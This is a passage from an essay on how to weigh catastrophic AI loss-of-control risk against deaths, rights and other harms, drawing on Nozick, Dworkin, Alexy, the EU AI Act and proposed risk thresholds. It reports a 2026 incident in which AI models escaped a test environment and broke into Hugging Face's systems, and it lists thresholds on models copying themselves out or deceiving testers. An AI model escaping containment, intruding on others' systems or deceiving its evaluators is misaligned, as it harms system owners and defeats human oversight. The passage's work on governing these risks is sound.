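The result also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn just as much whether or not they went ahead. If the country can discover the flaw only by using the system, it learns nothing by waiting, and handing over now is better. People learn some of what they know about AI systems by using them, which favours small, reversible trials over both a full release and a long delay.

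Arrow and Fisher's method covers both the inability to correct the outcome later and the loss of future choices for someone who values control only as a means to good outcomes. It leaves something out for someone who values making the choices for its own sake, because the table records only how many people live. The method also needs a figure for the bad outcome. Here that figure was the 4,000 deaths, but for a permanent loss of control it would be W again.

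### A strict ranking on German roads

In 2017, a commission appointed by the German transport minister to draw up ethical rules for self-driving cars adopted something close to a lexical order. Under rule 7 of its report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017), a car facing an unavoidable accident must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. So a car should wreck itself, at whatever cost, rather than injure a pedestrian. When nobody would be hurt, highly developed animals come before ordinary property.

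The commission recognised that this rule can fail. A car might avoid a person by hitting a road tanker and causing an oil spill, or by crashing into equipment that supplies a whole city with power. Such damage can injure people too, and the commission admitted that a car couldn't consistently minimise injuries without estimating these effects. The strict order is therefore a kind of rule of thumb. The commission kept it because the better calculation wasn't feasible, whereas engineers could build this rule and it seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases.

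The order also applies only once a crash is unavoidable. The commission was willing to license cars that would sometimes kill people, provided they did less harm than human drivers. It wrote that "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and opposed forcing people to use automated cars merely because they were safer. It separately banned trading one victim against another, but that ban rests on people's right not to be used, not on ranking lives above property.

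The guidelines weren't binding, as Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) pointed out. The priority became law on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) translate the clause to mean that a car that can't avoid causing harm must consider how important each thing at stake is and put human life first. This wording gives fixed priority only to human life and leaves injuries, animals and property to be weighed by importance.

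### The verdict on plans A and B

If preventing a loss-of-control event comes first, the company must choose plan A, which is a tenth as likely as plan B to lead to one but causes six more deaths a year. Over about 11,000 years, that choice would prevent one event and result in about 66,667 more deaths, which is the break-even value of W.

The rules in this section don't all agree, even though each puts catastrophe ahead of other harms in some way:

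| Rule | How strict it is | Plan A or plan B? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority for avoiding loss of control | Strict | A, however many deaths it causes |
| Maxipok | Rule of thumb | A |
| Jonas | Absolute prohibition | Neither |
| Gardiner | Applies only under his conditions | No preference, since both have the same worst outcome |
| Arrow and Fisher | Part of ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Depends on W and on what the company could learn by waiting |

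Someone who uses a single metric and sets W at 8 billion will also choose plan A, unless it causes over 720,000 more deaths a year than plan B. So for choices like this one, it makes little difference whether catastrophe has strict priority or just a very large weight. It matters much more when two plans have almost the same chance of catastrophe, because under the strict rule tiny differences in probability can decide every choice.

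The strict rule has another practical problem. Two plans almost never have exactly the same chance of catastrophe, so the company would rarely compare deaths at all. It would usually base the whole decision on the chance of catastrophe, which it knows least about, and ignore the number of deaths, which it can forecast better.

If the company treats similar chances of catastrophe as equal and lets deaths decide between them, its preferences can become circular. Suppose it ignores any difference smaller than a factor of two, and its three plans have chances of 10, 18 and 30 in a million and 10, 8 and 6 deaths. It prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because each has fewer deaths and a similar chance. But it prefers the first to the third, whose chance is three times as high, so a money pump becomes possible again. Fixed bands, such as 1 to 10 in a million and 10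 to 100 in a million, would prevent this circularity. They would also remove the obstacle that Debreu found, so a single score could reproduce the company's ranking exactly.

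## The view that rights are limits and not quantities

If a company put avoiding catastrophe before everything else, it would have to read all its users' private messages whenever that made losing control of AI even slightly less likely. Many people think this would be wrong, however much safer it made everyone. In their view, a right limits what people, companies and governments may do to someone, whatever the goal.

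### Keeping violations low or never committing one

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of caring about rights. One is to minimize the total number of violations, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights" because it adds up violations as a utilitarian adds up happiness. The other is to refuse to violate anyone's rights, even to stop other people from committing more violations. Nozick defended this second view, which treats rights as side constraints.

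Lecture notes from Pomona College describe a standard case in which a town sheriff can prevent a riot by executing an innocent person. If the sheriff refuses, rioters will kill ten innocent people. Anyone who wants as few violations as possible should favour the execution, because it would mean one violation instead of ten, but a side constraint forbids it. The notes add that the execution might have other consequences bad enough to outweigh ten lives. People might stop trusting the courts, for example. But that protects the innocent person only if the execution would in fact have such consequences.

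AI companies can face a similar choice. Suppose a government wants software to find its critics. If a company sells the government a limited version, the police will track 100 people. If the company refuses, a less careful rival will sell a better version, and the police will track 500. Minimising the number of violations would favour the sale, but a side constraint would forbid it if supplying the tool counts as taking part in the tracking.

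Suppose the company in the running example finds a plan E with the same chance of losing control as plan A but only 2 expected deaths a year instead of 10, because it secretly reads a million people's medical messages to catch errors. A single metric needs a weight for each breach of privacy. If one breach counts as less than 1/125,000 of a death, the million breaches add up to less than the eight deaths avoided, so plan E beats plan A. Someone who treats privacy as a side constraint rejects plan E without needing the weight.

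Side constraints give much less guidance on plans A and B, which impose small risks on many people without singling anyone out. If every risk of killing someone broke the constraint, nobody would be permitted to drive a car. Nozick devoted a separate chapter to acts that merely risk a violation, as an article in the magazine *Reason* points out.

Nozick based the constraints on people's ability to shape their lives according to a plan, which he thought gives a life meaning. According to an Essential Scholars introduction to his work (2022), this is why nobody may use another person merely as a means to someone else's ends. He concluded from his own list of rights that the only legitimate state is a minimal one protecting life, liberty, property and contract, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. Such a state couldn't enforce much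 of today's AI regulation, but people can accept that rights are constraints without accepting Nozick's list.

### Why refuse one violation that would prevent five?

Nozick saw the main objection himself, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed it in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). The objection is that if it is terrible to violate someone's rights, it seems irrational to forbid a violation that would prevent five others like it.

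Nozick replies that people are separate. Someone may accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits. When a sheriff kills one person to save ten, the person killed gets nothing in return, and no larger being benefits. This is a good reason not to treat society as one big person, but it doesn't settle the matter, since the ten are separate people too, and each has only one life.

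Another reply starts from the view, which most people accept, that you may keep both your kidneys even if giving one away would do more good. This permission would mean little if a stranger could take the kidney whenever that would do more good, so there must also be a rule against taking it. Scheffler accepted the permission but doubted the rule, because he thought a person's special concern for their own life explains why they needn't sacrifice themselves but not why they mustn't sacrifice someone else for a better result.

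The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that constraints concern people's moral status, and not only what happens to them. If killing one person to prevent five murders were permissible, everyone, including the five, would have the status of someone others may kill to prevent enough murders. Shelly Kagan answers that people might also have a status as beings worth saving, and that a constraint lowers this status.

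None of these replies seems decisive to someone who starts out wanting fewer violations, but that person can also accept a more practical defence. In the surveillance case, the company relies on its own forecast that a rival would do worse, and it has a financial interest in that forecast. Every rival can make the same argument. If they all do, the government gets its software from whichever company is quickest, whereas everyone would have been protected if they had all refused outright.

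### Trumps, and constraints that give way

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game, meaning that a government may not override a right just because doing so would make people slightly better off overall. He later tied this to a problem with adding up what people want, since some people want others to have less.

Suppose a million residents of a city would each pay $5 to have AI cameras follow the members of a small religious group, and the group's 1,000 members would each pay $1,000 to stop it. The tracking is worth $5 million to the majority and costs the minority $1 million, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. A right against such tracking would keep the majority's hostility from affecting the decision. Adler and Posner would reach a similar result by correcting the figures for spite, but an analyst would then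 have to decide which preferences to leave out, and that decision would protect the group in place of the right.

Dworkin's trumps aren't absolute, because he allowed a government to override one person's right in order to protect other people's rights or prevent a catastrophe. Nozick left open whether people may break his constraints to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Some philosophers, such as Michael Moore, hold that people may break a constraint once enough lives are at stake. On this view a police officer may not torture one innocent person to save two, but perhaps may do so to save a city.

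The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has argued that any choice of threshold leads to strange results. Suppose killing one innocent person is permitted only when it saves at least 1,000 lives. If 999 people are in danger, the constraint holds and they all die, but if one more person walks into danger, the killing is permitted and only one person dies. Defenders of thresholds can reply that the threshold is vague, like the boundary of baldness, or that people have to draw a line somewhere, as they do with speed limits. These replies make the oddity easier to accept, but whoever sets the threshold is still choosing a number.

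A constraint with a threshold gives different results from a heavy weight in a single metric when the harms on both sides are of the same kind. Whatever weight a metric puts on torture, torturing one person to prevent the torture of two others scores better than refusing, while a constraint with a high threshold forbids it. Losing control of AI could kill billions of people, which is past any plausible threshold, but a company's actions usually have only a small chance of preventing it, and defenders of thresholds disagree about whether a small chance is enough to override the constraint.

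### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's highest court had to decide a case much like the sheriff's. In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. With this incident and the September 11 attacks in mind, parliament passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them.

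If the plane has 150 passengers and is heading for a building with 1,000 people in it, shooting it down kills 150 people and doing nothing kills 1,150. Shooting it down shortens the passengers' lives by only minutes. It is hard to think of a way of counting lives that doesn't favour shooting.

Six frequent flyers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck it down. The court held that the state would be treating the passengers as objects, "killed as a means to save others", which violates their right to life and their human dignity. It called the argument that passengers accept the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long they have left to live. It added that people on the ground usually couldn't be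 sure the passengers were doomed, since a pilots' association had testified that fighter crews learn little from flying alongside. The state has a duty to protect the people in the building, but only by means the constitution allows.

The ruling forbids parliament to authorise the killing in advance, but the judges didn't decide how a criminal court should treat a minister who ordered it anyway in an emergency. They also didn't decide whether citizens might have to give up their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself.

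The court's description of the passengers as means is open to question. Their deaths don't help to save anyone, because shooting down an empty plane would work just as well. The passengers are closer to bystanders whom the air force would knowingly kill while destroying a weapon, and many philosophers who believe in side constraints allow such killing in some cases. The court's argument is stronger where it objects to the state deciding, on its own, that some innocent people's lives are no longer worth protecting.

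### Weighing rights in court

The court held, however, that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers could be lawful in principle, although the law was void as a whole because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it. The judges used proportionality review, which courts in many countries apply to most rights. Under this test, courts ask whether the government has a legitimate aim, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm to the right is out of proportion to the benefit. The court thought the interference with the attackers' right to life weighed less because they could save themselves at any time by turning away.

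Courts can reject many measures without weighing competing interests. Germany once banned puffed-rice sweets, such as Easter bunnies, that shoppers could mistake for chocolate. The Constitutional Court held that a label would protect shoppers equally well, so the ban was unnecessary.

When a measure passes the earlier tests, judges have to compare unlike things. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, put this comparison into a formula:

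weight of right A against right B = (I_A × W_A × R_A) ÷ (I_B × W_B × R_B)

In this formula, I is how seriously the decision would interfere with the right, W is how important the right is in general, and R is how reliable the evidence is. Judges grade an interference as light, moderate or serious, which count as 1, 2 and 4. Evidence counts as 1 if it is reliable, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, right A takes priority, and if it is below 1, right B does.

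Alexy's best-known example is the case of the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the payment as a serious interference with free expression, which Alexy scores as 4. "Born murderer" was part of a running joke that gave many people such labels, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most, which he scores as 2. If the two rights have equal general importance and the evidence on both sides is reliable, the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and free expression takes priority. "Cripple" was a serious humiliation, so that result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The rights are tied, and the court allowed damages for that word.

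In this case the numbers add nothing to the labels, because any numbers that put "serious" above "moderate" give the same results. They start to matter when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a city wants software that predicts which parents will abuse their children. The harm to children is serious, but it is only plausible that the software would prevent it. The interference with parents' privacy is moderate and certain.

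| Numbers for light, moderate and serious | Protecting children | Parents' privacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Privacy wins |
| 1, 2, 4 (Alexy) | 4 × ½ = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Tie |
| 1, 3, 9 (as in the Dutch risk assessment) | 9 × ½ = 4.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Children win |

The labels are the same in every row, but the result depends on the numbers someone chose. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* explains why. Multiplying and dividing require a scale like a yardstick's, and it is doubtful that constitutional values have one.

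In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), the Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis attacked the whole method of proportionality, arguing that it turns rights into quantities to be weighed against other quantities and hides moral judgements behind the language of measurement. He criticised a 1994 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that offended Catholics. The judges had weighed the film-makers' freedom against the feelings of offended believers. Tsakyrakis thought those feelings should not have been weighed at all, much as Dworkin would exclude a majority's hostility.

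Jürgen Habermas had earlier objected that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force. Alexy replied in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* that balancing has a rational structure: the more a measure interferes with one right, the more important the reason for it has to be. This rule is sensible, and judges can follow it without arithmetic. But it answers the charge of irrationality better than it answers Tsakyrakis, because it doesn't help judges decide which interests deserve any weight.

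Justice Antonin Scalia made a famous complaint about balancing in a 1988 US Supreme Court case on interstate trade. He wrote that comparing a state's interests with the burden on trade was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". He thought Congress should make such choices, because judges can't settle them by measurement and elected politicians may settle them by vote. The same could be said of W, the number of deaths that one loss-of-control event counts as. If W is chosen rather than measured, it matters a great deal whether a company's staff or a parliament chooses it.

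### Bans and acceptable risks in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a list of practices outright. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that they "inherently violate fundamental rights", which makes the bans sound like side constraints. The list originally had eight practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to add two more, and these bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

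Most of these bans have some weighing built in:

| Banned practice | Exceptions or tests |
|---|---|
| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | None |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or school | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Banned only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
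| Live face recognition by police in public places | Allowed for listed purposes, if necessary and proportionate |
| Selling a system that can make sexual images of real people without consent | If this isn't the system's purpose, depends on how foreseeable the images are and how good the safeguards are |

Police may use live face recognition for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, they have to consider the "seriousness, probability and scale" of the harm if they don't use it, and of the consequences for everyone's rights if they do. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use, although in an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The ban therefore allows exceptions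 subject to a proportionality review, and it resembles a constraint that can be overridden when enough is at stake.

The ban on sexual images shows how hard it is to apply an absolute rule to a general-purpose product. Nobody may sell a system intended for making such images, but an ordinary image generator might also produce them if a user tries hard enough. Its seller breaks the rule only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. So the seller has to estimate a probability to know whether it has broken the ban. That seems unavoidable, because the only way to make the probability zero is to stop selling image generators.

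The Act, including its bans, doesn't apply to military, national security or research uses, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. An intelligence agency may therefore use AI in ways that the police may not.

The Act applies a looser rule to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or judging creditworthiness. Providers must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable", according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. They must also test systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. The Act doesn't define "acceptable" or explain how to combine a risk of injury with a risk of discrimination into one overall risk.

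Someone who thinks of rights as limits will find it odd to call any risk of discrimination acceptable. But every hiring system, human or artificial, has some chance of treating someone unfairly, and EU discrimination law still protects the person it happens to. Article 9 of the EU AI Act limits how carelessly a company may design a product, but it does not permit the company to discriminate.

### Rights assessments and remedies

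Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must describe how, when and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a regulator.

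This requirement was one of the most contested parts of the Act. According to Gill-Pedro, a law scholar at Lund University, the Commission left it out of its proposal, Parliament added it, and governments resisted it. Critics still complain that organisations don't have to consult affected people meaningfully. Article 27 also doesn't set a level of harm to rights at which an organisation must abandon its plans. An assessment makes a right harder to overlook, but other law has to establish the right.

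The 2026 amendments did not change the six parts of the assessment, but they let organisations reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. They also delayed Articles 9 and 27 by 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, Article 9 applies from 2 August 2028. Public authorities that already use high-risk systems may have until August 2030.

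Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that the discussion of AI risk has the wrong focus. They say companies and experts treat risk as a property of models that they can measure and then reduce with "safeguards" and "mitigations", which draws attention to technical fixes and away from people's rights, accountability, and redress for victims. They also argue that every list of AI risks reflects somebody's choice of what to name and measure.

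One of Domino and Weedon's examples is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Press reports called the agent "rogue". Investigators described several human decisions that contributed to the break-in, but treated governance as outside their remit. Domino and Weedon think stories about an out-of-control model make it easier to forget those decisions.

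Those who see rights as limits have a point about remedies. A company that breaks one of the Article 5 bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* also lists a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation of some decisions. The fine doesn't go to the person whose face the police scanned, and the Act itself gives that person no compensation. A single metric would hide this gap, because it counts a remedied harm and an unremedied harm as one violation each unless an analyst adds a term for the difference.

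The argument is weaker as a criticism of people who worry about catastrophe. Technical safeguards protect rights too, since a model that breaks into other people's computers violates the rights of whoever owns the data. A remedy also requires a victim who survives, a culprit who can pay and a court that can force them to. All three conditions can be met when a hiring system rejects someone because of a disability. Courts could do very little for anyone after a permanent loss of human control, so nearly all the protection against it has to come beforehand.

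## The view that each kind of harm needs its own limit

A company can set separate limits for loss of control of AI, deaths, fraud and discrimination, and release a model only if it stays within all of them. This lets the company guard against loss of control without ranking it above every other harm or adding it to a total. Pluralists who think lives and democracy can't be measured on one scale can accept this approach, and so can people who think a common scale exists but nobody knows how much weight each harm should get.

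### One breach is enough

Formally, a plan passes only if, for every kind of harm i,

P(Sᵢ > sᵢ) ≤ Lᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the amount of harm i in a year, measured in a unit that suits it, sᵢ is a fixed severity, and Lᵢ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that severity. A limit on fraud might allow a 1% yearly chance of losses above $500 million. If a plan breaks one limit, the company may not go ahead, however far the plan stays below the others. For a harm that happens every year, such as ordinary accidental deaths, limiting the expected number is simpler.

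Plan A brings 10 expected deaths a year and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control. Plan B brings 4 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance. Whether they pass depends on the pair of limits:

| Limit on deaths | Limit on losing control | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 50,000 | Passes | Fails on control |
| 5 | 1 in 5,000 | Fails on deaths | Passes |
| 5 | 1 in 50,000 | Fails on deaths | Fails on control |
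| 12 | 1 in 5,000 | Passes | Passes |

Filling in this table doesn't require a value for W, the number of deaths that one loss-of-control event counts as. The estimates can also be fairly rough. Plan A would still pass on the first line if its chance of losing control were double the estimate.

A single limit on the total lets a company make up for more of one harm with less of another. Suppose W is 100,000 and the total may not exceed 15. Plan A scores 11 and plan B scores 14, so both pass. A plan with no deaths and a 1 in 7,000 chance of losing control also passes, with a score of about 14.3, although that chance is fourteen times plan A's. On a graph with deaths on one axis and the chance of losing control on the other, a limit on the total allows every plan below a sloping line, while separate limits allow every plan inside a rectangle.

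Separate limits are also less extreme than a strict priority for avoiding catastrophe, because they can rule out even the plan with the lowest chance of losing control if it causes too many deaths. Unlike side constraints, they allow some chance of each harm.

Both plans pass in the last row of the table, so the limits don't help anyone choose between them. Many industries also require companies to make risks below the limit "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues trace this principle to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. It usually means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, the company would have to look for affordable ways to make both plans safer, but it still couldn't tell whether saving six lives a year is worth a tenfold higher chance of losing control.

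### Harms without a severity scale

The formula assumes that analysts can measure how severe each harm is. They can measure deaths and dollars, but there is no unit for how much a court has been weakened. Campos and colleagues avoid this problem by capping the yearly chance of an event described in words, such as damage to critical infrastructure, so only the chance needs a number. A similar limit for democracy might allow a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a court has to annul a national election because of material people made with the model.

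Someone still has to estimate the probability. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking the scenario into steps and consulting experts through a Delphi survey, in which they answer, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. For example, the experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete for a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into one of America's 500 largest listed companies to rise by 10 percentage points. Developers can then use that task as a test.

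A separate limit is practical for hacking, because people can test the steps involved. It is much less practical for democracy, partly because democracies often weaken without any single event like an annulled election. A limit on a described event would miss most of a slow decline like Hungary's. A limit that described a gradual change could capture it, but it would then be very hard to tell how much one model contributed.

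Campos and colleagues also compare a numerical risk tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among different abilities. A company that wants its model to be good at coding might allow a higher risk of cyberattacks and less risk of other kinds. Dividing a total this way requires measuring every risk in the same unit, so the resulting limits belong to the single-metric view, even if they look separate. A limit on a described event can be set independently, because it isn't a share of a total.

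In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to discuss when numerical risk estimates are appropriate. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend such estimates wherever they are feasible. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because organisations already report attacks and minor damage will probably come before major damage. They say the severity of losing control of AI is hard to estimate because the outcomes vary so much, and they call for research on measuring it. But they write that damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative".

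For harms of that kind they recommend tiers built from scenarios, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. Suppose the scenario is a government that uses AI to punish journalists. In the lowest tier, one ministry might test software that scores reporters for loyalty. In the middle tier, officials might use the scores to deny a few reporters visas or press passes, and in the top tier they might do so routinely across the country. Each tier would require particular safeguards, and the company couldn't release a model that belonged in the top one. The company could set these limits without converting harm to journalists into an equivalent number of deaths.

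Caputo and colleagues don't explain whether "inherently qualitative" means that rights have no unit or that researchers haven't found one yet. The difference may not matter much to a regulator who needs a limit now. It matters in the longer term because Caputo and colleagues also expect more areas to be quantified as measurement improves, and someone who thinks rights have no unit would want some areas to stay unquantified.

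They see a similar difficulty with benefits. It is unclear, for example, how to compare a rise in national income with the lives that a terrorist might take with AI's help. They conclude that the tiers should cover only harms until researchers can make such comparisons properly. This is a cautious choice, but a company that ignores benefits will sometimes hold back a model that would have prevented more deaths than it caused.

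### The Berkeley proposals

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, went further and drafted thresholds for eight kinds of risk. They work at the University of California, Berkeley, and revised their draft after two workshops with outside experts. These are five of the eight:

| Risk | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers or technical manuals |
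| Autonomy | The model can copy itself or smuggle itself out of the company's computers |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive the people who test it |
| Discrimination | The model does worse on fairness tests than industry standards accept, and outcomes differ substantially between groups |
| Economic disruption | The model can displace many jobs, without remedies such as a basic income, and leave large groups of people with no means to live |

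The list shows how many harms people can limit without converting them into deaths. One common check for discrimination divides one group's success rate by another's. If a bank's software approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is 0.7. According to Raman and colleagues, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, provided that analysts also check people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

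But most of these thresholds aren't limits of the kind in the formula. Several describe what a model can do, others describe what happens to people, and hardly any includes a probability. Whoever applies them must also decide what words like "substantially" mean. Raman and colleagues regard the list as a template, and want regulators and companies to add levels of tolerance and likelihoods. One of their examples of a more complete threshold still has x% and y% instead of numbers.

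They write that "Intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify accepting them. But crossing a threshold may lead only to stronger safeguards, not a halt to the release, because they have deliberately set the thresholds well below the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. For an open model, which people can download and modify, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. This margin is sensible, but it means that there are two limits, and nobody has yet set the absolute one.

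### Chemical plants and rockets

The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über den Schutz vor Störfällen* (1991), an ordinance on major accidents, protects people and the environment from severe damage. It covers, among others, sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. Assessors rate the possible damage on separate scales, such as one for deaths and one for polluted water, so a spill that poisons a river can count as severe even if nobody dies.

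The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, replaced its separate limits on expected casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016). The old limits were 30 in a million each, and the new one was 1 in 10,000. A casualty is a death or a serious injury, so the limit counts the two equally, whereas Britain's railways have counted ten major injuries as one death. Merging the three limits was easy because regulators had already decided how to weigh injuries against deaths when they defined a casualty.

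The same FAA rule gave launch and reentry separate limits, though. One of the regulations it amended, the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 435.35* (2016), limited the total risk and also limited the chance that any one person becomes a casualty to 1 in a million per mission. The limit on the total alone would permit a mission that put one household under a 1 in 10,000 risk and nobody else under any, but the individual limit rules that out. Even people who measure all harms in one unit may therefore want several limits if they care who bears the risk.

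These examples suggest combining harms that already share a unit and keeping the others apart. For AI, that would mean one limit on deaths from all causes and separate limits on loss of control and damage to democracy. The examples show that a government can run a workable system that keeps pollution and deaths apart, but not that the Swiss were right to do so.

### What experts said about separate limits

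In September and October 2024, Jonas Schuett and several colleagues, including staff at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, asked experts about limits for AI. They invited 379 people and 166 took part. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report how far these people agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five of the statements bear on separate limits:

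| Statement, in short | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be different risk thresholds for different types of harm | 1.22 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| Because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
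| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause until it no longer does | 1.27 |

The score of 1.22 clearly supports separate limits for different harms, which the survey illustrated with deaths and economic damage. It doesn't necessarily support the idea that harms have no common unit. Someone who could convert every harm into dollars might still want separate limits, perhaps because different officials are responsible for them.

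The score of −0.67 is harder to interpret. The statement appeared next to others about whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold or more than two. Some people may have rejected it because they also wanted a lower threshold, below which a risk needs no further attention, rather than because they objected to one number for every harm. About a tenth said they didn't know, one of the highest shares in the survey.

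The third statement argued against a strict rule, so agreeing with it meant opposing automatic bans. Such a rule is the core of the view that one breach is enough, and the average of zero means that the experts as a group neither supported nor opposed it. The statement also gave the unreliability of estimates as its reason, so it is unclear how people who disliked strict rules for other reasons answered. The experts were much more willing to stop work over a red line, which the survey defined as a model ability that no safeguard makes acceptable. This is probably because abilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate.

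Only about 115 to 120 people answered each of these questions. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, and almost half of the participants who gave their location lived in the United States or Britain. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive. They also note that they didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have encouraged people to think they are. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

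The experts were also fairly evenly divided over how to set the limits, with mild support for using expert opinion (0.63), copying other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Cost-benefit analysis would bring back the weights that many supporters of separate limits hope to avoid.

### Risks just under the limit

A plan can stay within every limit and still be very dangerous overall. Suppose each of eight kinds of disaster has its own limit of 1 in 50,000 a year, and a company's model is exactly at the limit for all eight. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 1 in 6,250 a year. If ten companies do the same, it is about 1 in 625. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies together, whereas most discussion of AI risk management is about one company at a time.

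Koessler and colleagues argue that narrower categories of harm need stricter limits, since each covers a smaller part of the overall risk. Likewise, a limit for one month has to be stricter than a limit for a year. They also warn that a yearly limit could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Another answer is to add a limit on the chance that any of the disasters happens. This doesn't require a common unit for harms, because analysts add probabilities, not severities. But it counts all eight disasters equally, which is acceptable only if each is so bad that even one would be too many. Smaller harms are harder to combine. If a model slightly weakens the courts, slightly increases fraud and causes a few more deaths, no one can add up these effects without weights, so someone has to judge the result as a whole.

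A limit can also let a tiny difference in risk decide which plan passes. Suppose the limits are 12 deaths and a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing control. Plan F causes 12 deaths and has a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing control, so it passes. Plan G causes no deaths but has a 1 in 49,999 chance, so it fails. The two chances differ by about 1 in 2.5 billion, which amounts to about three expected deaths even if losing control would kill all 8 billion people. Someone who used 8 billion for W would prefer plan G, and so would almost anyone who used a lower figure.

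Defenders of limits can reply, correctly, that nobody could measure such a small difference. This is one reason Caputo and colleagues want safety buffers, which are larger where estimates are less reliable or the danger is greater. If the estimated chance of losing control could be wrong by a factor of ten, a company with a limit of 1 in 50,000 would have to aim for 1 in 500,000, and plan A would fail. A buffer protects people from estimates that are too low, but it only moves the cutoff, which any yes-or-no rule must have.

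### Moving the borders between categories

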